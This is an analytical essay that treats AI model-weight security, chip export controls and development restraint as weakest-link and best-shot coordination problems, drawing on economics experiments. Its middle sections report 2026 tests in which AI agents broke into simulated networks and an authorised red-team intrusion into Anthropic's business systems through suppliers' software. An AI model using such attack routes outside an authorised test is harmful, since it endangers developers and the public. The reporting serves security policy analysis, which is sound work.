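Communication is the best-supported way to help groups coordinate. Pledges tripled the success rate of weakest-link groups with a known threshold, and Devetag and Ortmann list several other experiments in which messages that cost nothing to send, such as "I intend to play 7", helped groups reach the best equilibrium. Costly signals work too. When van Huyck and colleagues auctioned off the right to play, groups overcame the coordination problem completely, perhaps because people who have paid a high price to play are unlikely to choose a low number.

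Lower costs also help. With the payoffs from the Texas experiment, cutting the cost of a unit of effort from 10 cents to 2 would lower the confidence you need in each of the others from 95% to 85% in a group of fifteen, and from 84% to 56% in a group of five. Making a safety measure cheaper can therefore reduce the trust people need in each other, especially in small groups.

Groups can also keep effort high by starting small. In an experiment by Roberto Weber that Devetag and Ortmann describe, small groups established a habit of high effort and then grew slowly, and newcomers who knew the group's history kept the habit going. This would favour starting an agreement with two or three developers and adding others later.

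The evidence on visible choices is more mixed. Showing everyone the full range of choices after each round seems to help small groups, but it made little difference in the Texas experiment. Duffy and Feltovich let best-shot players watch one other pair, but this had no significant effect. Seeing that someone chose a low effort doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to choose a high one. Seeing others' choices seems to help most when people have already announced what they intend to do, because others can then tell whether they lied.

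Leaders can help if they have real power. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon had groups elect someone to decide everyone's contributions. The groups mostly elected generous people, replaced those who didn't require full contributions from everyone, and reached full provision, although in some cases a bare majority made the others pay. No one holds that kind of authority over the world's AI developers. Fatas (2015) found that letting groups punish low contributors by excluding them also raises contributions, but this was particularly effective when the average or the highest effort counted, and less so under the weakest-link rule, where groups need it most.

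### From students to states and companies

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory. They argue that most of what helps in experiments, such as talking and dealing with the same people repeatedly, is normal in real life. They concede that researchers in this field have paid little attention to whether their results apply elsewhere. The percentages above shouldn't be taken as forecasts for AI. The effects of group size, cost and broken promises are more likely to carry over, because they follow from the structure of the game and not from who plays it.

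The small sums in the Texas experiment are a less serious objection than they may seem, because multiplying every payoff by a million wouldn't change the 50% break-even point for an actor who cares only about average returns. That point depends on the ratio of the cost of effort to its benefit, which the experimenters set at one half. A government that expects an enormous loss from an AI disaster, and can reduce the risk with little effort, would need much less confidence that the others will do their part. A company that expects to bear only a small part of the loss, and would be delayed for months by safety work, might need more.

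The more serious problem is that the players in these experiments were alike. Everyone in the Texas and Vienna groups had the same costs and stakes, and the weakest-link rule should work best under those conditions. Those groups failed through mistrust alone. States and companies would face mistrust too, but like H and L, they would also want different amounts of safety.

The players also had no reason to want anyone else to do badly. AI developers compete, so communication may affect them differently. Carlsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Cason and colleagues in which two groups competed, and talking within each group made the overall result less efficient. Meetings between rival developers might build trust, but meetings within a single company or alliance could just as well help it race harder.

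Finally, the Texas students could lose a dollar, see what had gone wrong and try again, but the large groups still learned to expect the worst of each other. AI developers might get fewer attempts. Some of their work to reduce risk is also hard for outsiders to see, so a developer could suspect the others of holding back even when none of them is.

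## Is the security of model weights a weakest-link problem?

The public good here is that nobody has a dangerous AI model unless its developer chose to give them access. One theft is enough to end it. Weights are files, so a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring and can pass copies to anyone. The developer can't recall the copies, and excellent security at other companies can't undo the theft.

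Only the holders of comparably capable models count as links. Nobody gains much by stealing a model that is worse than one they can download for free, so a careless company with an old model does little harm. Every holder of a copy counts, including any cloud company or partner that runs the model for its developer. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but predicts that developers will increasingly keep them inside data centres.

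Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and their yearly risks of theft are 2%, 5% and 30%. If the risks are independent, the chance of a year without a theft is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.70, or 65%. Halving the first developer's risk raises this to 66%, while halving the third's raises it to 79%.

Weight security is a weaker-link good in this example, because the same proportional improvement does 21 times as much good at the least secure developer as at the most secure one. Even perfect security at the first two developers would only raise the chance of a safe year to 70%. Weight security isn't strictly weakest-link, though, because those two developers' risks still lower that chance by about five percentage points.

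This result depends on how much a given effort reduces risk. If removing one percentage point of risk took every developer the same effort, a point from the last developer would help only 1.4 times as much as a point from the first, and the problem would look more like summation. It is probably better to assume that the same effort halves any developer's risk, since a careless company still has easy fixes available that a careful one has already made.

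The risks also build up over time, because a theft can't be undone. If nothing changed for three years, the chance of no theft over that period would be 28%. If the third developer's model were too weak to be dangerous, the yearly chance of no theft would rise from 65% to 93% without anyone improving their security. The result therefore depends heavily on which developers count as links, and that changes whenever a developer catches up or falls behind.

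### When the thief can choose

The example treats each developer's risk as fixed, but a thief with the resources for one serious attempt a year would look for the easiest target. The table compares the original case, in which every developer faces an independent risk, with the case of this thief. In the thief's case, the same percentages are the chance that an attempt on each developer would succeed.

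| Change | Chance of no theft, independent risks | Chance of no theft, one thief who picks the softest target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 70% |
| First developer goes from 2% to 1% | 66% | 70% |
| Second developer goes from 5% to 2.5% | 67% | 70% |
| Third developer goes from 30% to 15% | 79% | 85% |
| Third developer goes from 30% to 1% | 92% | 95% |

If the thief chooses which developer to target, the rule is strictly weakest-link. Nothing the first two developers do has any effect until the third improves. In the last row, the third developer has got down to 1%, so the thief moves on to the second, where an attempt has a 5% chance of success. The money the third developer spends on getting from 5% to 1% therefore protects only that developer, because the overall chance of a theft stays at 5%.

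Diversion also gives developers with similar security strong reasons to outdo each other, which is the opposite of free-riding. Suppose the second developer's figure were 29% instead of 5%. The third could cut its own from 30% to 28% and divert the thief to the second. Its own risk would fall from 30% to zero, while the world's would fall by only one percentage point. But a developer that is already far more secure than the softest target gains no protection from this thief by improving its security further.

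Real thieves also care how valuable the model is. With a 30% chance of success against the third developer and 5% against the second, a thief would switch to the second only if its model were worth more than six times as much. A state might be able to attack all three at once, in which case the independent version is closer to the truth.

Varian models a contest between one defender and one attacker, but not a choice among targets. The defender gains v if the system holds and pays c for each unit of effort x. The attacker gains w if it fails and pays d for each unit of effort y. The chance that the system holds depends on the difference, x − y. Varian concludes that the outcome depends on which side has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. If c/v is below d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If d/w is lower, the defender has to make the greatest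 effort it can, and the attacker keeps attacking.

The second half of this seems right, but the first half is too optimistic. Suppose H values success at 10, pays 1 a unit and supplies 2.30 units for a 90% chance of success. An attacker who would gain 5 from failure and also pays 1 a unit has a higher ratio of cost to value, 0.2 against H's 0.1, so by Varian's rule the attacker should give up. One unit of attack isn't worth its cost, since it raises the chance of failure only from 10% to 27%, which is worth about 0.86. But each further unit achieves more than the one before. An attack of 2.30 units cancels H's defence and raises the chance of failure from 10% to 100%, which is worth 4.50. To make that unprofitable, H would need about 5 units, more than twice what Varian's rule implies. In this example the rule holds only for attackers who can supply at most about 1.3 units, so it fits a small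 gang better than a state.

### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, proposed a five-level security scale that people in the field still use. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the report covers 38 distinct attack methods and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one.

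| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

The scale is defined by what attackers can do, so a company's level can fall even if its defences stay the same. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make less well-resourced attackers increasingly capable. If a criminal group with a good model can do what only a state agency could do in 2024, defences that met level 3 in 2024 may no longer meet it.

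Developers don't publish the level they have reached, as the speaker in *Security* pointed out, so outsiders have to infer it. Probably none has reached level 5, because Nevo's essay proposes a national effort to get American developers there, and the first version of a shared specification for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. It is hard to tell from public evidence whether the leading American companies are nearer to level 2 or level 4.

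Even less is public about developers outside the United States. Some of the best-known Chinese models, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, have open weights, so nobody needs to steal them, but it is unclear how well their developers guard unreleased models. A company's published policies are also weak evidence of how hard its weights would be to steal. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, and notes that most such measures are still voluntary.

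Outsiders cannot tell which developer has the 30% risk, or whether any does. This is a problem for a weaker-link good, because most of the benefit comes from improving one particular actor. An attacker who targets several developers may find out which one is vulnerable before any government does.

### What attackers managed in 2026

Attacking has quickly become easier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through a small, weakly defended one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports results on a much harder network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both of the OpenAI models in the title compromised it in every completed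 run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A frontier developer's weights should be a harder target than this network. But in Varian's terms, d has dropped sharply for anyone who can get such a model without its safeguards, and stealing the weights is one way to do that.

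Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes another set of tests, which involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

Cheaper attacks seem to hurt the least careful organisations most. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and at lower cost, which leaves less room for error at organisations that neglect the basics. This is what one would expect of a weaker-link problem, although the attacks were on organisations in general, not specifically on AI developers.

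Defenders can use the same models. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Fortune (2026). If AI cut the costs of attack and defence by the same proportion, Varian's comparison of ratios wouldn't change. But a careless developer is also likely to be slow to use AI for defence, so the gap in security between developers could widen even if the average improved.

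The closest thing to a public test of a frontier developer's security came in October 2026, when the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to attack Anthropic's systems under a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws. The agents got into business systems in under 12 hours through software supplied by other companies. The data they reached included salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Anthropic says they didn't reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

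The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral's draft report describes a severe mismatch between what attackers can now do and the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security and hadn't disclosed all its testing. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to its suppliers' products. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

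Each company has an interest in its own version, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic needs its customers' trust. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Washington Post's request. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem in how Anthropic managed its suppliers. He considered the problem common and difficult, but thought Anthropic could have handled it better.

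Both sides could be right, because different parts of a company's defences work differently. When an attacker has many alternative ways in, security depends on the worst-guarded one, which in this case was a supplier's product. But the strongest layer matters most if the attacker has to get through several in turn. Varian compares this to a city with several walls, of which only the highest counts. If the business systems and the weight store would each independently stop nine attackers in ten, only one in a hundred would get through both. The intrusion showed that the business systems were weakly defended, but it gave little information about the weight store's defences, beyond the fact that one start-up didn't get past them.

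If developers share a supplier, a flaw in its product can expose all of them, so thefts from them will tend to happen in the same years. In the example with yearly risks of 2%, 5% and 30%, complete overlap would give a 70% chance of no theft, the same as the weakest-link figure. That is slightly better than the 65% for independent risks, but years with a theft would be worse, because a thief might get more than one model.

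One developer's failure can also raise the risk for the others. 凤凰网 reports that hackers broke into OpenAI in September with help from Claude, a rival's public product. A stolen model with no safeguards would presumably help attackers more. Weight security is therefore somewhat closer to a strict weakest-link problem than the example suggests, since the first theft would weaken every other developer's protection.

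People can also gain access to a dangerous model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, members of an online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. A security commentator quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said the controlled release had "failed at its weakest link", and pointed to a contractor. The damage from this kind of failure is easier to limit than the damage from weight theft, because a developer can cut off access to its own servers.

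### Don't developers protect their weights anyway?

A frontier developer spends enormous sums on a model and sells access to it, so it has commercial reasons to keep the weights secret. This should reduce free-riding a good deal. Most public goods don't come with such an incentive; a country can't sell asteroid defence, for example.

The commercial motive accounts for only part of the harm from a theft. A company loses business if a competitor runs its stolen model, but it may lose much less if a criminal group uses the model to attack hospitals. In the two-actor example, an actor working alone accepts a remaining risk equal to the cost of effort divided by what it has to lose. A developer that bears a tenth of the total harm will therefore accept ten times the ideal risk.

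The commercial motive to protect weights may also be strongest for the developers whose extra security would help least. The market leader has the most to lose and is probably among the more careful already. A developer with a comparable model but few customers has less to lose, and one that plans to publish its weights in a few months has hardly any commercial reason to guard them until then. Commercial value therefore raises high security efforts more than low ones, although the low ones matter most under a weaker-link rule.

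Security also slows work, for example by making it harder for researchers to access the models they are studying. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims for rules that reduce productivity as little as possible. In a race between developers, the delay could be a bigger deterrent to adopting strong security than the financial cost.

Victims could try to protect themselves instead, like the resident in Brooks's story who builds a dyke around their own land. After the December test, the National Cyber Security Centre said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the calculation of risk for all organisations. Better defences everywhere would make a stolen model less dangerous. But every hospital, bank and power company would need them, which is likely to cost far more than guarding the weights at a handful of developers.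 Cyber defences also do nothing against other uses of a stolen model, such as help with making biological weapons.

### How much time does security buy?

If anyone can download an equally capable model a few months later, guarding the weights only delays the danger. AISI found in July 2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. At the newer rate, a thief who steals a model on the day of its release has it 4 to 7 months before an open-weight equivalent is available, and a thief who steals it three months later has a lead of only 1 to 4 months.

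The gap may not stay that small. AISI warned that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and a joint test with its American counterpart found that the newer Kimi K3 still trailed the leading closed US models. The gap also depends on whether developers keep choosing to publish the weights of such capable models. The figures count from a model's public release, so someone who steals a model before then gains a longer lead. Security therefore matters most while a developer is still testing a new model.

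A few months' delay can help a lot if defenders use the time. Mozilla's 271 fixes, for example, help only people who install them before attackers have a similar model. The value of a developer's security therefore depends on what others do, and guarding the weights perfectly for six months achieves little if nobody patches anything.

Thieves can also steal knowledge instead of weights. A later RAND report extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. Weights can be kept in one place, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, which makes them far harder to contain. They can turn up in messages and meeting transcripts like those Cathedral's agents reached. A rival with enough chips could use the insights to build a comparable model sooner, without stealing the original weights.

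### Inventing the tools and using them

Designing better security is close to a best-shot problem, because one good design for a secure data centre can serve every developer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an example, since a specification needs to be written only once. Adoption is a weaker-link problem, because a design protects only the weights of companies that use it.

The example of the three developers shows how the two stages interact. Suppose someone invents a tool that halves the cost of security effort. Each developer accepts a remaining risk in proportion to that cost, so if all three adopted the tool, their risks would halve and the chance of a year without a theft would rise from 65% to 82%. If only the first two adopted it, the chance would rise to just 68%.

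Nevo's proposed national sprint could fund much of the work of inventing new security measures, and the United States has enough at stake to fund it alone. But if only American developers used the results, thieves would have more reason to target foreign developers with comparable models, unless the United States also helped those developers protect their models.

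## Which rule do controls on AI chips follow?

Stolen know-how is of little use without enough chips to apply it. The United States and some of its allies therefore limit who can buy advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and some writers hope these limits could one day help enforce a treaty. The work has three stages. Suppliers have to refuse a restricted buyer, someone has to stop other buyers from reselling to it, and engineers have to invent ways of checking what people do with the chips they own.

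### Who can block the supply?

The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and a handful of firms, mostly South Korean, supply the fast memory that each chip needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good that the nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 makers.

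Whether one state can block the supply alone depends on how many firms make each input. Suppose a country needs 100 units each of two inputs to make 100 chips. One foreign firm sells the first input, and three foreign firms, each in a different country and able to supply 100 units, sell the second. The government that hosts the single firm can cut the country's chip output to zero alone. The three governments that host the others can do so only by acting together, because if one of them lets its firm keep selling, output stays at 100.

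Denial is therefore a weakest-link problem among the makers of the same input, and each input has very few makers. Across different inputs it is a best-shot problem, because chipmakers need all of them and the tightest control sets the limit. If the Dutch government refuses to let EUV machines go to China, a lax South Korean policy on memory won't enable China to make the chips that need those machines.

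The weakest-link part also depends on the capacity of the firms that keep selling. If the one firm that kept selling could make only 20 units, the country's output would fall from 100 to 20, so the other two firms' refusals would have had a large effect.

### The rules in late 2026

American policy has both loosened and tightened this year. Since January, officials have decided case by case whether to allow exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sales of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of its sales to American users, and an American laboratory has to test a sample first. The bureau still presumes it will refuse exports of anything more powerful. So far the change has had little effect. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen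 Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

In May the bureau confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). A broader rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that rents Chinese-owned companies computing power equivalent to at least roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is American-owned.

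Dutch and Japanese controls cover chipmaking machines, not finished chips. The Dutch company ASML has never had a licence to ship an EUV machine to China. The American commerce secretary told ASML that one might be operating there, which the company denies (Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Immersion machines use a technology older than EUV but can still make fairly advanced chips. The Netherlands began requiring licences for the better models in 2023 and widened the requirement in 2024. Japan, home to ASML's only established competitor in immersion machines, put 23 types of chipmaking equipment under licence in 2023. China can still buy some immersion machines and have them serviced.

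A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, aims to close that gap. It would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones, and if they didn't, the United States would impose its own restrictions on their equipment (EconoTimes (2026), *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*). The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could end ASML's business in China (Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The minister is working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill, and has raised the possibility of countermeasures (Ma (2026), *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). Still, the Dutch government joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and AI, in June (Gore-Langton (2026), *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting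 ASML export curbs*).

The dispute shows how denial differs from building dykes. In Varian's model, an actor has good reason to match its partner's effort. But when one supplier refuses a customer, the customer turns to the other. Suppose two supplier states each value complete denial at 5, and sales to the restricted buyer are worth 3 to each if both sell but 6 to a state that sells alone. If both refuse, each gets 5, but either could get 6 by selling. Both would have a reason to keep refusing only if selling alone were worth less than 5. So having few suppliers doesn't guarantee success, and the last one still refusing may be the one with the most to gain from selling.

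The Netherlands probably also values denial less than the United States does, which puts it in L's position in the two-actor example. The United States could compensate the Netherlands for doing more, but the MATCH Act would penalize it for doing less. This may work because much of the world's chipmaking equipment contains American technology, but it gives other suppliers a reason to remove that technology from their equipment.

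### When the customer becomes a supplier

China's own chip industry adds a link that no foreign government controls. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) write that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, is on course to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls limit its most important ways of scaling up.

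Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's total output, a ratio of 1 to 25, understates how much Huawei weakens the controls, because China would have bought only part of what Nvidia makes. If Nvidia makes 100 units of computing power and China would have bought 20 of them, Huawei's 4 units already replace a fifth of what a complete ban on Nvidia's sales to China would deny. If Huawei's output doubled each year relative to Nvidia's, it would replace four-fifths after two years and all of it during the third.

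A new chip designer still needs memory and chipmaking machines, so the supply of chips that escapes the controls can't grow faster than the scarcest remaining input allows. A shortage of fast memory probably limits Chinese production now, but Chinese memory makers plan to expand in 2027 and 2028. As Huawei grows, controls on finished chips depend more on controls on memory and machines. Those controls will in turn depend more on controls further up the supply chain if Chinese firms learn to make memory and machines themselves.

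Denial also speeds this up, by giving Chinese buyers no alternative to Chinese products. The Chinese government seems to agree, since it restricted imports of Nvidia's less powerful H20 when the United States allowed sales of it again in July 2025. American sellers argue from this that moderate sales would slow Huawei down. They may be right about chips, but they would profit from those sales, and every chip sold adds to China's computing power in the meantime.

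### Resale through third countries

Chips can reach a restricted buyer without any supplier state agreeing to it. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the best estimate of the total smuggled into China through 2025. Its central estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of all the computing power in China.

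Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips allegedly diverted from legitimate channels in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for allegations that might be false, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, most likely about 25%. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handles, which gave 700,000.

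The agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because both methods rely on guesses about what investigators miss, and some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence. Earlier estimates are broadly similar. For 2024 alone, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, compared with Epoch's 169,000.

Trade statistics provide a partial check on smuggling estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). Smuggling could be minor for Nvidia's sales and still very large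 for China, because Epoch's figure of 660,000 is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power.

If smugglers can pick any route, policing resale is a weakest-link problem with many links, much as a thief of model weights can look for the developer with the weakest security. But the number of smuggled chips also matters, whereas a thief needs to steal a model's weights only once. Suppose 60,000 chips a year leak through one country, 30,000 through a second and 10,000 through a third. Closing the first route stops 60,000 chips a year if smugglers can't switch routes, 30,000 if they can move half of those chips to other routes, and none if they can move them all. Policing resale follows the summation rule in the first case and the weakest-link rule in the last.

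The known cases suggest that large operations divert most of the chips. Two companies account for nearly nine-tenths of the volume in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. One is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies smuggling. Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of its chips in an audit but later said it had located substantially all of them. The other is the American server maker Supermicro, some of whose staff face charges. Without Megaspeed, Supermicro would account for about four-fifths of the volume. Large schemes are probably easier to detect, so their true share may be lower, but stopping a few of them would still keep many chips from being diverted.

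Grunewald describes a common pattern in which a little-known company orders far more chips than it has any clear use for. A Bangkok firm reportedly received servers that would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred. Sellers could notice such an order before the servers left the factory. The United States can therefore avoid some of the weakest-link problem by checking buyers at the source, without waiting for every transit country to hire inspectors. It also makes sense that the new licence requirement covers five countries at once, since smugglers would find it harder to switch from one to the next.

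Renting chips requires no smuggling, and until November a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips legally in a Malaysian data centre, provided that the owner wasn't Chinese. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented ones, and Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. The new rule depends on cloud companies in many countries finding out who ultimately owns their customers, and a smuggler who can set up a front company to buy chips can also set one up to rent them.

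### Checking how people use chips

Inventing ways to verify chip use is much closer to a best-shot problem. Belfield collects several ideas, including a registry with a unique number for every advanced chip, random audits of data centres, and features on the chip that report its location. In another, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run won't respond in time, and the test doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

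One working design could serve every country, and the United States or Nvidia could easily pay for it alone. But China has little reason to accept a location tracker that only American engineers have examined, since it might also contain a back door. A second team that checks the first team's design would therefore help the two countries reach an agreement, which makes the design stage better-shot rather than strictly best-shot.

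But using the invention would require every maker of advanced chips, Huawei as well as Nvidia, to include it. Chips already sold would need some other form of inspection, though they become less important with time. If the world's stock of computing power doubled every year, today's chips would make up an eighth of it after three years.

### What if models need fewer chips?

Governments have used training compute as a sign that a model might be dangerous because they can measure it before training starts, though they often learn what the model can do only afterwards. Belfield describes 10^26 operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the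 frontier. A regulator who looked only at models above the threshold would have missed them.

Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. A threshold meant to catch that capability would have to fall to about a sixth of its level each year. Belfield describes the threshold as one that will rise so that it keeps covering only a few leading models, which means it can't also keep catching a fixed capability as algorithms improve.

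Efficiency gains can even turn a summation problem into a weakest-link problem without any country's border controls getting worse. If a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips and ten lax countries each let 15,000 through, governments can prevent it by closing any four of the ten routes, because the other six supply only 90,000. If the same capability takes about 16,700 chips a year later, they have to close nine. If it takes 2,800 after two years, they have to close all ten.

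Belfield concedes that large algorithmic improvements would make compute-based schemes much less attractive. The schemes would still have some use, because whoever has more chips can also use the better algorithms, run more copies of a model and do more experiments. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Chip controls can probably keep a rival behind for years, but they are much worse at preventing it from reaching any particular capability.

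### Good for some, bad for others

A more basic objection is that denying chips to China isn't a global public good, but a private benefit to the United States that places much of the burden on others. The stated purpose of the January rule is to maintain American technological superiority, and the rule protects American customers from delays in getting chips. The London think tank Chatham House argues that both the United States and China put national advantage before cooperation, and that Pax Silica rests on shared economic interests, not common principles. Ma, writing in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a researcher who accuses Washington of placing its own authority above other countries' sovereignty.

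The main reply is that a private motive doesn't rule out a public benefit. If the security of model weights is a weaker-link good, having fewer developers with dangerous models leaves fewer places to steal one from. That would benefit China too, since a pandemic engineered with a stolen model would also harm people there. But the benefit is uncertain because it depends on whether the leading developers use their lead to be more careful, and slowing development is a problem of its own. Stopping American developers would also reduce the number of places just as well. The case that chip controls provide a public good is far stronger when the buyer is a terrorist group, which nearly every government would want to stop, than when it is China, a country of 1.4 billion people.

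Ansink and Weikard (2025), in *Agreeing on public goods or bads*, model this kind of disagreement. Each actor i has a preferred level βᵢ of something that everyone shares, and can make a costly effort gᵢ to push the actual level G up or down. Efforts add up, and the payoff is:

βᵢ × G − G²/2 − gᵢ²/2

Without an agreement, each actor's push equals the gap between the level it wants and the level it gets, gᵢ = βᵢ − G. If two actors want levels of 1 and −1, they push equally hard in opposite directions and the level stays at zero. Each ends up half a unit worse off than if neither had pushed.

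Both actors can gain from an agreement even if they aren't evenly matched. If one wants a level of control of 3 and the other wants −1, the contest ends at 0.67, with payoffs of −0.94 and −2.28. The best joint agreement sets the level at 0.80, with payoffs of 2.00 and −1.20. The level barely changes, and almost all of the gain comes from the two sides no longer working against each other.

Ansink and Weikard also give an example with four actors, who want levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

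| Who cooperates | Effort of the actor who wants 1 | Wants 2 | Wants 3 | Wants 4 | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The two who want most | −1.43 | −0.43 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.43 |
| All four | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 2.35 |

When the two keenest actors work together, their combined effort rises by 1.29 but the level rises by only 0.43, because the strongest opponent resists harder and the actor who had been content starts to resist too. In the similar case of the MATCH Act, pressure for tighter controls led a fairly cooperative ally to discuss countermeasures.

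More surprisingly, agreement among all four is stable, so no member gains by leaving, provided that those who gain most can compensate the others. In the standard model of an ordinary public good, with identical actors and the same kind of costs and benefits, stable coalitions have at most two members. Ansink and Weikard find that everyone cooperates unless the actors are nearly identical, because ending a wasteful contest gives them gains to share.

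Expecting this for chips would be too optimistic. Some of China's spending in response goes toward a domestic chip industry that it would want anyway, and an agreement wouldn't recover that money. The model also leaves out the value each side may place on being ahead. In the model, agreements are binding, but Chatham House judges enforceable ones politically untenable for both countries at present, partly because China can't accept inspections that expose model weights and training processes. Verification methods that reveal only whether a chip is in use would remove part of that obstacle.

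## Is holding back dangerous development or release a weakest-link problem?

Chip controls slow someone else's AI development, but a developer can also slow its own by delaying a training run, keeping a finished model off the market or not publishing its weights. If that makes the world safer, everyone benefits, including the developers that carried on as before.

Suppose the danger depends on the most capable model anywhere. Capability then follows the best-shot rule, and restraint follows the weakest-link rule. If every developer could reach a capability of K, and developer i stops short of it by xᵢ, the most capable model is at:

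max(K − x₁, …, K − xₙ) = K − min(x₁, …, xₙ)

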